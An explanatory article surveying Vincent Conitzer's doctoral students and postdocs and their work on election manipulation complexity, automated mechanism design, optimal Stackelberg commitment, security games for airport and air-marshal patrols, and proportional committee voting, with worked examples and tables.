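# Vincent Conitzer's students and their influence on game theory, social choice and cooperative AI

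## Conitzer's early work and the problems his students took up

Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist who works on game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), voting and, more recently, the safety of artificial intelligence. He taught at Duke University from 2006 to 2022 and then moved to Carnegie Mellon University. He has trained about twenty doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, most of whom went on to university posts or technology companies. Much of their work grew out of three questions from his own student years: whether computational difficulty can protect an election from strategic voters, whether a computer can design the rules of an auction or a vote, and what a player should do when they have to reveal their plan before the opponent moves.

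Conitzer studied applied mathematics at Harvard and then took a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon under Tuomas Sandholm. His dissertation, *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (2006), won the first Victor Lesser award for theses on autonomous agents. Duke hired him the same year in computer science and economics, and in 2011 promoted him directly from assistant to full professor. He was then Duke's youngest full professor, according to Carnegie Mellon's announcement *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. He returned to Carnegie Mellon in 2022 and now directs its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). He also held a part-time post at Oxford from 2020 to 2025, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute alumni* page, although his Carnegie Mellon staff profile, *Vincent Conitzer*, still lists it.

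### Games, votes and mechanisms

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability one third.

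Social choice is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. The familiar plurality rule elects the candidate with the most first places. With three candidates, the Borda rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and the candidate with the most points wins. The choice of rule can change the winner. If three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A wins under plurality by 3 votes to 2, but B wins under Borda by 7 points to 6.

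Mechanism design reverses the usual approach of game theory by starting from a desired outcome and looking for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid never sets the price, no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them.

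### Hardness as a defense against strategic voting

Manipulation means voting against one's true preferences to get a better result. A voter who prefers Nader to Kerry to Bush, and knows that Nader cannot win, does better to put Kerry first. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that every voting rule gives some voter a reason to lie in some situation if the rule uses no randomness and any of three or more candidates could win. The only exception is a rule under which one voter's ballot alone decides the result.

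In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed a way around the theorem: a manipulation may exist and still take too long to find. Computer scientists have a standard for "too long". They count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the input. They call a problem NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for a huge family of other problems, for many of which nobody has ever found one. (An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and itself belongs to the family.)

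In the early proofs, the number of candidates can grow without limit, but many real elections have three or four. Brute force works with so few. A lone voter who knows everyone else's ballot can try all 24 rankings of four candidates. Even a coalition of n voters with equal weight has at most (n + 1)^(m!) ways to vote on m candidates, because only the number of ballots of each kind matters. For fixed m, this bound is polynomial in n.

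In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* (Journal of the ACM, 2007), Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang studied elections in which voters have unequal weights, as shareholders or party blocs do. They assumed that a coalition of manipulators knows all the other votes and asked whether it can make its favorite candidate win. For each voting rule they considered, they found the exact number of candidates at which this question becomes NP-complete.

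| Rule | How it picks the winner | Hard from |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Never |
| Cup | Knockout of pairwise votes, bracket known beforehand | Never |
| Borda | Points by rank | 3 candidates |
| Veto | Fewest last places | 3 candidates |
| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places | 3 candidates |
| Plurality with runoff | Top two go to a second count | 3 candidates |
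| Copeland | Pairwise wins minus pairwise losses | 4 candidates |
| Maximin | Best result in one's worst pairwise contest | 4 candidates |
| Randomized cup | Knockout with a bracket drawn after the vote | 7 candidates |

Under plurality, the coalition's problem is easy because its best strategy is always for everyone to vote for the favorite. Under the veto rule, it can be hard. Take three candidates, p, a and b. Suppose the other voters have put p last with a total weight of 9 and have never put a or b last, and the coalition backing p has a total weight of 20. For p to win outright, a and b must each be put last with a weight of at least 10, so the coalition has to split into two groups of exactly 10. Members with weights 8, 6, 4 and 2 can do this by pairing 8 with 2 and 6 with 4, but no such split exists for weights 12, 4, 2 and 2. This is easy to check with four members, but with hundreds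 of members and large weights, deciding whether an even split exists is the partition problem, a classic NP-complete problem.

The result for weighted coalitions with perfect information also applies more widely, because Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, had already shown that, under weak assumptions, hardness in that setting carries over to a single voter with an ordinary ballot who is unsure how the others will vote. Conitzer and colleagues thought manipulation was a greater danger with software agents, because an expert needs to write a manipulation program only once, and any number of unsophisticated voters can then run copies of it.

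NP-hardness offers limited protection against manipulation because it concerns the worst case. A rule can be NP-hard to manipulate and still be easy to manipulate in almost every real election. Conitzer recognized this before his students took up the problem. In the summer of 2006 he gave a talk entitled "Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate", and two years later his student Lirong Xia was lecturing on conditions under which rules are frequently manipulable.

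### Letting a computer design the mechanism

Economists usually design a mechanism by proving a theorem about a class of settings. Conitzer and Sandholm asked whether a computer could instead find the best mechanism for a specific setting, an approach they named automated mechanism design.

In a small example, a seller has one item and faces one buyer, who values it at 2 or at 5 with equal probability and knows which. A mechanism here consists of four numbers, the chance of receiving the item and the payment for each value the buyer might report. The computer chooses these numbers to maximize the seller's expected revenue, on the condition that neither type of buyer gains by misreporting or loses by taking part. The goal and the conditions all use weighted sums of the four numbers, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The best mechanism sells only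 to a buyer who reports 5, at a price of 5, for expected revenue of 2.5. Selling to the low-value buyer as well would bring in 1 from that buyer on average, but the price for the high-value buyer would have to fall from 5 to 2, losing 1.5 on average.

The appeal of automated mechanism design is that it can handle settings too irregular for a general theorem, but the programs it requires there can become very large. With ten bidders and five possible values each, the mechanism must specify an outcome for each of nearly ten million combinations of reports. If the designer also rules out lotteries, each outcome's probability must be 0 or 1, and the problem is no longer a linear program, the form that made it easy to solve. Mingyu Guo, the first of Conitzer's computer science doctoral students to finish, took up this difficulty in his 2010 dissertation, *Computationally Feasible Approaches to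 Automated Mechanism Design*. In a 2021 award citation, IFAAMAS, the foundation behind the main conference on autonomous agents, credited Conitzer with helping to define the field.

### Optimal commitment

Game theorists usually assume that players move at the same time. In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analyzed markets in which one firm moves first and the other reacts. Any game in which a leader commits and a follower observes and responds is now called a Stackelberg game. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) uses the following game to explain the advantage of leading. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

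| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader: Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does (1 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 2). The follower can work that out and picks Left. Up and Left is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 1.

If the leader visibly and irrevocably commits to Down, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 2. A promise would not be enough, because once the follower chose Right, the leader would switch to Up and get 3. The follower would expect this and stay with Left.

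The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose she plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The follower then expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so he picks Right, and she gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Moving closer to an even mix brings her closer to 2.5. At one half each, the follower is indifferent, and she gets 2.5 if he breaks the tie in her favor. This works only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If he saw the outcome, he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and she would gain nothing by randomizing.

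With suitable tie-breaking, a leader who commits to an optimal mixed strategy does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, since she can always commit to her equilibrium strategy. Committing to a single action can leave her worse off. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who knows she will play rock can win by playing paper.

Finding the best commitment in a larger game can be treated as solving a different game, in which the leader's first move is to choose a mixed strategy. Standard methods are hard to apply to that game because it has infinitely many first moves. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages helps little, since a leader with ten actions still has more than four trillion mixed strategies to try.

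Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper, *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, gave a method that avoids the search. Take each follower action t* in turn and ask for the best the leader can do while making t* a best reply. If p(s) is the probability of leader action s, and u_L and u_F are the two players' payoffs, the problem is:

- maximize Σ p(s) · u_L(s, t*)
- subject to Σ p(s) · [u_F(s, t*) − u_F(s, t)] ≥ 0 for every follower action t,
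- with the p(s) nonnegative and summing to 1.

This is a linear program. The leader solves one for each follower action, discards those with no solution, and chooses the solution that gives her the highest payoff. In the example, let p be the probability of Up. Right is a best reply when p is at most one half, and the leader's payoff is then 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is at most 2.5. Left is a best reply when p is at least one half, and her payoff is then p, which is at most 1. Her best payoff is therefore 2.5, which she gets by setting p to one half.

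The method runs in polynomial time, while nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players. But the same paper also proved that optimal commitment becomes NP-hard with three players, or when the leader is unsure what the follower wants. Those cases left open problems for Conitzer's students. Two of them, Joshua Letchford and Dmytro Korzhyk, wrote dissertations on commitment and its use in security games, where a defender assigns guards to targets that an attacker has been watching.

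If the follower in the example breaks the tie by answering the even mix with Left, the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that this problem is typical. When both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a single action that is safe against ties or a genuine mix that is vulnerable to them. The leader can break the tie by changing her mix to 0.49 and 0.51, which lowers her payoff by only 0.01. But a follower who then picks Left by mistake loses just 0.02 and leaves her with 0.49. Human attackers do make such mistakes, which is a real objection to a security agency using the textbook answer unmodified.

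The 2006 paper received an Influential Paper Award in 2022. IFAAMAS described it as the algorithmic foundation of the field of security games (*Awards*, 2022).

### Counting the students and tracing the influence

Conitzer's 2022 curriculum vitae lists twelve doctoral students and ten postdocs or mentees, twenty-one people in all because Aaron Kolb appears in both groups. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vincent Conitzer* entry has only eight students, omitting Kolb, Rupert Freeman, Catherine Moon and Caspar Oesterheld. The database depends on what people send in, and some cases are debatable. Kolb's main adviser was the economist Attila Ambrus, and Liad Wagman had a second adviser, Curtis Taylor. Hanrui Zhang and Oesterheld had not finished their doctorates in 2022. Zhang finished in 2023, and Oesterheld had finished by the time MATS, a research program in AI safety, wrote its profile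 *Caspar Oesterheld*. The 2022 list also predates newer students, such as Emanuel Tewolde at Carnegie Mellon.

Conitzer's influence on his students is hard to trace. Their many joint papers with him show that they worked on the same problems, but not who had the ideas or what the students would have done with a different adviser.

Use by people unconnected to Conitzer is better evidence that a result matters. Lecturers at the University of Illinois, for example, teach the Up-Down game and the linear programs with credit to the 2006 paper. But Conitzer wrote that paper with his own adviser, before he had any doctoral students, so its fame is not evidence of theirs. Later citations are not all independent, either. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the 2006 work to leaders who can also promise payments,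 and Oesterheld was Conitzer's student.

Deployed systems are stronger evidence of influence, since an agency had to trust the theory enough to act on it. Bulinski and colleagues list several built on commitment models, including ones for Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals and the Coast Guard. But credit is harder to assign. The 2009 article on the airport system has six authors, led by James Pita and including Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, and neither Conitzer nor any of his students is among them. An agency's use of a schedule also doesn't show whether the schedule stopped an attack.

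Laboratories, grants and professorships are another possible sign of influence. FOCAL began with $3.5 million in gifts, but the funders gave the money before the lab had produced anything, so the amount reflects what they hoped for. When a university hires a former student as a professor, the hiring committee is judging the student's whole career up to that point, which other mentors also helped shape. Xia, for example, went to Harvard and Freeman to Microsoft Research before either became a professor.

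## The first Duke students, 2006 to 2013: voting and security games

Five students finished doctorates with Conitzer between 2009 and 2013. Liad Wagman was in economics and the other four in computer science.

| Student | Year | Dissertation | First post | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liad Wagman | 2009 | *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* | – | Professor, Illinois Institute of Technology (2022) |
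| Mingyu Guo | 2010 | *Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design* | Lecturer, University of Liverpool | Lecturer, University of Adelaide (2022) |
| Lirong Xia | 2011 | *Computational Voting Theory* | Postdoc, Harvard | Professor, Rutgers (2026) |
| Joshua Letchford | 2013 | *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* | – | Sandia National Laboratories (2022) |
| Dmytro Korzhyk | 2013 | *Security Games: Solution Concepts and Algorithms* | Two Sigma | Google (2022) |

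The posts dated 2022 come from Conitzer's curriculum vitae, which names only one employer each for Wagman and Letchford.

Guo worked on auctions in which nobody needs the revenue, such as neighbors bidding to use a shared car. The usual payments keep bidders honest but take money out of the group. Guo and Conitzer found the refunds that return the largest guaranteed share of that money. Each bidder's refund depends only on the other bids, so bidders cannot raise their own refunds by lying.

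Wagman studied online votes in which one person can vote under several names. If extra names cost nothing, a rule that makes them useless has to ignore most of what the voters want. Wagman and Conitzer showed in 2008 that even a small cost per name changes this. With two alternatives, their best rule picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, though it does much worse against groups that share the cost.

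### Elections with incomplete ballots

Most voting rules require every voter to rank every candidate. This is impractical when the candidates are thousands of ways to divide up a set of tasks, and often unnecessary, since a few of the voters' preferences may settle the result. In 2005 Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang defined two kinds of winner for elections with incomplete ballots. A possible winner wins under at least one way of completing the ballots, and a necessary winner wins under every way.

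Suppose three voters choose among A, B and C under the Borda rule. The first ranks them A, B, C and the second B, A, C, so A and B have 3 points each and C has none. The third has revealed only that she prefers A to C. A wins with 5 points if she ranks A first, and B wins by 5 points to 4 if she ranks B first. A and B are therefore both possible winners, neither is a necessary winner, and C cannot win. It makes sense to ask her next whether she prefers A to B. If she does, A is a necessary winner, and there is no need to ask how she ranks B and C.

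In *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, Xia and Conitzer (2011) studied how hard it is to identify possible and necessary winners when votes count equally and the number of candidates is unlimited. Under Borda, checking for a necessary winner is easy. To test whether candidate A is sure to win, an algorithm can take each rival in turn and complete every ballot in the way that most helps that rival against A. If no rival can catch up, A is a necessary winner. Checking for a possible winner is harder because a single completion has to stop every rival from beating A, and moving one rival down a ballot moves another up. Xia and Conitzer proved this problem NP-complete for Borda, even when each ballot leaves at most four pairs of candidates unordered. Konczak and Lang had claimed an efficient method for it, but their proof contained a subtle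 mistake.

Both questions are easy to compute under plurality and veto, and both are hard under Copeland. The results for maximin are the same as for Borda. With a fixed number of candidates and equally weighted votes, both questions are easy for any rule that a computer can run efficiently, so the difficulty matters mainly for software agents choosing among many options.

The possible-winner problem also includes strategic voting by a coalition as a special case, in which the other voters' ballots are complete and the coalition's are blank.

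### How often a coalition can change the result

In *Generalized Scoring Rules and the Frequency of Coalitional Manipulability*, Xia and Conitzer (2008) showed that how often a coalition can manipulate an election depends on its size relative to the number of voters, n. If the coalition has about n^p members with p below one half, the chance that it can change the result is at most of order n^(p − 1/2), which shrinks to zero as n grows. If p is above one half but the coalition is still a vanishing share of the electorate, the chance that it can elect any candidate it likes approaches 1.

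The square root comes from the way random votes add up. If 10,000 voters each toss a fair coin to choose between two candidates, the typical margin is about 100 votes, the square root of 10,000. Ten more voters acting together can decide the result only if the margin is about 10 or less, which happens roughly 8 percent of the time. A bloc of 1,000 more voters could almost always decide it.

The theorem assumes that the number of candidates is fixed and that the ballots of voters outside the coalition are independent draws from the same distribution. For large coalitions, it also assumes that this distribution favors no candidate, as when every ranking is equally likely. If instead each of a million voters chooses the first of two candidates with probability 51 percent, her expected lead is 20,000 votes and its typical fluctuation only about 1,000. A coalition of 4,000 would nearly always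 succeed in a balanced election of that size, but here it has almost no chance.

In a generalized scoring rule, each ballot adds a list of numbers to a set of running totals, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. Xia and Conitzer knew of no commonly studied voting rule outside this class. A year later, their paper *Finite Local Consistency Characterizes Generalized Scoring Rules* (2009) described the class by two general properties, so that others could check whether a new rule belongs to it without having to guess the right totals.

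These results weakened the case for hardness as a defense. Even if the worst cases are hard, comparing a coalition's size with √n is usually enough to predict whether it can succeed in a random election. Hard elections might still have been common when the coalition's size was close to √n. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, examined coalitions of size c√n and found that the chance of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c increases, without the sudden jump that often accompanies hard instances in other problems.

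A coalition that knows it can manipulate an election still has to find the ballots that will do it. In *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation*, Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia (2010) nearly solved this problem for rules that give points by rank, by treating the assignment of points as a problem of scheduling jobs on machines. If a coalition can succeed in an election with m candidates, their efficient algorithm finds winning ballots for the coalition plus at most m − 2 extra members. For example, with five candidates, a coalition of 500 that can only just win needs at most three more members. They also proved that the exact problem is NP-complete for one such rule with only two manipulators, but because of the algorithm, this kind of hardness can stop a coalition only when it has few or no votes to spare.

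Real voters follow parties and one another, so a theorem about independent ballots can't show that real elections are easy to manipulate. Xia has spent much of his later career on this weakness. Since 2020 he has used models in which an adversary picks the worst distribution for each voter from a permitted set, and the ballots are then drawn at random. His 2023 paper *The Impact of a Coalition* also lets the adversary alter some of the ballots. For the older case in which all rankings are equally likely, Xia found that the probability that a coalition of size B can manipulate an election with n voters is, for many common rules, within constant factors of B/√n until it levels off.

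Xia moved from Harvard to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 2013 and to Rutgers in 2024, where he is deputy director of DIMACS, a center for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science. His CV lists six doctoral students who finished between 2018 and 2024. One, Sujoy Sikdar, became an assistant professor at Binghamton University, and a former postdoc, Rohit Vaish, went to the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, according to Xia's home page. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists five academic grandchildren of Conitzer, all through Xia. A current student, Qishen Han, has begun to combine social choice with large language models. David Pennock, who mentored Xia during an internship at Yahoo in 2010, also advises Han.

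### Guarding targets against an observer

Korzhyk and Letchford worked on the commitment problem instead. Its main application is the security game, in which an attacker picks a single target and each player's payoff depends only on which target is attacked and whether a guard is there. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues in Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California set out this model in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (2009).

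A simple security game has one guard and two targets, an airport terminal and a garage. The attacker gains 3 from an unguarded terminal, 1 from an unguarded garage and nothing if he meets the guard. If the guard never leaves the terminal, the attacker can gain 1 by attacking the garage. If the guard is at the terminal with probability 3/4 and at the garage otherwise, the attacker expects 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 at the terminal and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 at the garage. Any other probability would let him expect more than 0.75 at one of the targets.

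The 2006 commitment method needs one variable for every possible placement of the guards, which means about 10 billion variables for 10 guards and 50 targets. In *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) replaced these with one probability for each pair of guard and target, 500 in all. If the probabilities for each guard and for each target add up to at most 1, a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that there is a way to choose randomly among actual placements that produces exactly these probabilities.

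The shortcut can fail when a guard covers several targets at once, as an air marshal does by flying out and back. Suppose there are two outbound flights, X and Y, and two return flights, x and y. One marshal can fly X and x or Y and y, and another can fly X and y or Y and x. If each marshal takes each of their two round trips half the time, their probabilities of being on any given flight add up to 1, as if all four flights always had a marshal. But any round trip by the first marshal shares a flight with any round trip by the second, so together they cover only three flights.

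Korzhyk and colleagues showed which versions of the problem have efficient algorithms.

| Targets covered by one guard | Interchangeable guards | Guards with different limits |
|---|---|---|
| One | Efficient | Efficient |
| Two | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Three | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the air marshal problem, each tour covers two targets, and marshals differ in which tours they can take because of their locations and hours. The problem is NP-hard even if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

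### When the attacker may not be watching

A defender often cannot tell whether an attacker is watching her patrols. She wants the optimal commitment if he is, but if he isn't, the two sides in effect move at the same time, and the usual recommendation is a Nash equilibrium strategy. These strategies can differ, as they do in the Up-Down game. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, a joint paper of Conitzer's and Tambe's groups, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) showed that in many security games the defender doesn't have to choose between them. If there is a single attack, and a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender also doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the attacker will play, because any of her equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of his.

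The proof uses the fact that extra cover on a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker if he strikes there. From this, Korzhyk and colleagues derived that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best expected payoff. If an optimal commitment left him with more than this minimum, the defender could start from a strategy that achieves the minimum and slightly reduce the cover on the targets he liked best under the commitment, until he again preferred them. Each would still have more cover than under the commitment, so she would be better off, and the commitment would not be optimal. To reduce cover on only some targets, she must be able to send a guard to only part of a schedule.

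Security at Los Angeles airport meets the condition, because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place. Air marshal schedules do not, because marshals have to complete their tours. A marshal could in theory travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but an attacker would hardly believe that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking.

The same paper includes an artificial example of how much can go wrong when the condition doesn't hold. In it, one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

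| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, if guarded | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Attacker, if unguarded | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Defender, if guarded | 10 | −2 | 1 |
| Defender, if unguarded | 9 | −3 | 0 |

The defender would much prefer an attack on target 1. If she guards the first pair with probability p, the attacker expects 5 − 3p from target 1 and 4 − p from target 2. She can raise p to one half and he will still choose target 1, which gives her a payoff of 9.5. But if he cannot see her plan, she has no reason to send the guard to targets 3 and 4, which he will never attack. In the Nash equilibrium she always guards the first pair, he attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

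Such cases seem to be rare. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. With one attack and guards who had to cover two or three targets together, the optimal commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games, and in none once there were enough possible schedules. The air marshals have many schedules, which suggests that their optimal commitment is usually a Nash strategy too, although random payoffs only roughly approximate real ones.

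With several simultaneous attacks, the two plans often differ. A defender may fear an attack on a target where guards would do little to reduce the damage. Guards there are useful if the attacker is watching and can be deterred, but otherwise she does better to send them where they limit the damage. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives an efficient algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium in these games and proves that finding the optimal commitment is NP-hard, which reverses the usual order of difficulty.

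### Learning the follower's preferences and playing over several moves

To compute the best commitment, the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs. In 2009, Letchford, Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala asked whether a leader who doesn't know them could learn what to do by committing repeatedly and watching the replies. In the Up-Down game, the follower answers Right when the probability of Up is below one half and Left when it is above. A leader who knows only that a switching point exists can find it to within a thousandth in ten trials, by halving the range of possible values each time. With more actions, the leader searches in a similar way for the boundaries between regions of mixed strategies.

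This approach suits a setting with many quick interactions and a follower who responds to each one without trying to mislead the leader. Airports have few attacks to learn from, and a patient opponent could mislead the leader about its payoffs by responding deceptively early on. The alternative is to plan for several types of follower at once, which the 2006 paper had proved NP-hard. Letchford and colleagues showed that, in general, no efficient algorithm can even find a good approximation unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

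Letchford also studied games played over several moves, where a leader can commit to actions she would later regret. For example, she can threaten to punish a certain move, and if the threat works, she never has to carry it out. In 2010 he and Conitzer found an efficient way to compute the leader's best commitment in two-player games without chance events, where both players see every earlier move. Adding chance events or hidden moves makes the problem NP-hard. This is a serious limit for security, where patrols run into delays and neither side sees everything the other does.

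### From theory to patrols

The first deployed system, ARMOR, had scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007, according to the first version of the joint paper (Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2010). IRIS, for the Federal Air Marshal Service, followed in 2009. In 2011 the Transportation Security Administration was evaluating a third system, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports. PROTECT, a system for Coast Guard patrols, went from development into use in Boston the same year. Tambe's group built all four systems.

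The group could take two things from Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper: the idea of computing an optimal mixed commitment, and the method of solving one linear program for each reply by the attacker. DOBSS, the solver behind ARMOR, handled the harder case of several attacker types by combining the separate programs into one larger program with yes-or-no variables for the attackers' choices. Such programs can take very long to solve in the worst case but were manageable at the airport's size. The solver, the payoff estimates and the work with the agencies were the California group's own.

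ARMOR was already running when Conitzer's students Letchford and Korzhyk published their first papers on commitment. Korzhyk answered a complexity question that Tambe's group had left open while working on the air marshals. The two students explained which of these problems a computer can solve exactly and when the commitment model is safe to use. Conitzer's and Tambe's groups later shared a military research grant of $1.25 million a year, led by Tambe, from which Conitzer expected about $570,000 over five years.

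### The objection that real attackers are not ideal followers

In the model, the attacker knows the defender's probabilities and picks the best target. Real attackers may see only a few patrols, miss undercover officers and choose badly.

The objection that an attacker may not see the patrols has a good answer. Where the condition on schedules holds and there is one attack, the optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it whether or not anyone is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues extended this to a defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching. They showed that a plan that is best both when observation is certain and when it is impossible is also an equilibrium plan for every probability in between. They added that the Nash model relies on a strong assumption too, because an attacker who cannot see the patrols must work them out from the defender's payoffs,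 which he is unlikely to know.

None of this helps if the attacker makes mistakes, a problem Korzhyk and colleagues left aside. Tambe's group addressed it with quantal response, a model from behavioral economics in which the attacker chooses a target worth U to him with probability proportional to e^(λU). At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he gets closer to always picking the best target. PROTECT used this model for the Coast Guard. The model is more realistic, but someone has to choose λ, and data from volunteers playing an attacker in a computer game are doubtful evidence of how terrorists behave.

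Poaching offers better data because poachers set snares repeatedly and rangers record where they find them, so researchers can fit a model of the attacker to past behavior. Tambe's group moved much of its work to poaching after the airport and port systems. Theorists have continued to test the original model. *Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games* (2022) extended the analysis of when the two plans agree to include a third player, and the 2026 result of Bulinski and colleagues exposed the model's weakness around ties. Most published accounts of the airport, air marshal and Coast Guard systems come from the people who built them and are more than ten years old, so they are weak evidence that the agencies still use these systems in 2026.

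## The later Duke group, 2012 to 2024: fairness, strategic data and human values in AI

After 2012, Conitzer's students and postdocs worked less on games between guards and attackers and more on fair decisions, data supplied by people with a stake in the outcome, and building people's moral judgments into software.

| Name | Role in the group | Subject | First post | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
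| Yuqian Li | Ph.D. 2016 | Auctions and computing game solutions | Google | Pony.ai (2022) |
| Rupert Freeman | Ph.D. 2018 | Social choice and fair decisions | Postdoc, Microsoft Research | Assistant professor, University of Virginia |
| Yuan Deng | Ph.D. 2020 | Dynamic mechanism design | Google Research | Research scientist, Google Research |
| Hanrui Zhang | Ph.D. 2023 | Learning from strategic data | Postdoc, SLMath, Berkeley | Assistant professor, Chinese University of Hong Kong |
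| Markus Brill | Postdoc 2013–15 | Social choice | University of Oxford | Assistant professor, TU Berlin (2022) |
| Michael Albert | Postdoc 2016–18 | Automated design of robust mechanisms | – | Assistant professor, University of Virginia (2022) |
| Yu Cheng | Postdoc 2017–19 | Combining judgments, strategic data | – | Assistant professor, Brown (2022) |
| Anilesh Krishnaswamy | Postdoc 2019–21 | Strategically withheld data | – | Google (2022) |

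The posts dated 2022 come from Conitzer's curriculum vitae, and the others come from the home pages of Zhang and Deng, from Google Research, and from Darden, the Virginia business school where Freeman teaches. Zhang started in 2017, while Conitzer was still at Duke, but earned a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. The economists Aaron Kolb (2016) and Catherine Moon (2018) also finished in these years. The other postdocs were Troels Bjerre Lund, Angelina Vidali, Taiki Todo and Jana Schaich Borg, all of whom held university posts in 2022.

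Li stayed closest to the earlier work on commitment. In *Game-Theoretic Question Selection for Tests* (2017), Li and Conitzer considered an exam whose question bank has leaked. A candidate can memorize only some of the answers, so the examiner commits to a probability for each possible set of questions, much as a defender commits to probabilities for patrols.

### Fair shares of seats and money

In an approval election, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. The simplest way to fill several seats is to elect the candidates with the most approvals, but this can give every seat to one group's candidates. Suppose 12 voters are filling 3 seats. Eight of them approve A, B and C, and the other four approve only D. Then A, B and C win with 8 approvals each, and a third of the voters elect no one they approve.

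*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard that rules this out. Three of its six authors, Brill, Freeman and Conitzer, were then at Duke. Under the standard, with n voters and k seats, if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them must approve a winner. In the example n/k is 4, so at least one of D's four supporters must approve a winner, which means D has to be elected.

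A simple procedure always finds a committee that meets the condition. It elects the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves that candidate, and repeats with the remaining voters. Suppose that at the end some n/k voters who share an approved candidate approved none of the winners. Their candidate had at least n/k remaining supporters in every round, so each of the k winners must have satisfied at least n/k new voters. Together the winners would then have satisfied all n voters, which contradicts the assumption that some were left out.

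In the example, this method elects A (or B or C), then D, and then any other candidate, so the eight voters may get only one representative. Aziz and colleagues therefore defined a stronger condition, extended justified representation. If at least ℓ · n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, one of those voters must approve at least ℓ winners. Under this condition, the eight voters are entitled to two seats.

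Of the rules they examined, only proportional approval voting always meets the stronger condition. The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed it in 1895. A committee earns 1 point for a voter's first approved winner, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A, B and C score 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 14.7, while A, B and D score 8 × 1.5 + 4 = 16. Finding the best committee under this rule is computationally hard. Thiele's faster version elects one candidate at a time. Sweden used it briefly in the early 1900s, but it can fail even the weaker condition. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) later gave an efficient method for finding a committee that meets the stronger condition.

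Under both conditions, a group has no further claim once one of its members is satisfied. Brill, Israel and colleagues (2021) asked in *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* whether every member could have the same guarantee. This is often impossible. With four voters and two seats, for example, any two voters who approve a common candidate deserve a seat. Suppose Ann approves X, Y and Z, while Bob approves only X, Carol only Y and Dan only Z. Bob, Carol and Dan each form a deserving pair with Ann, so each is owed an approved candidate, but two seats can satisfy only two of them.

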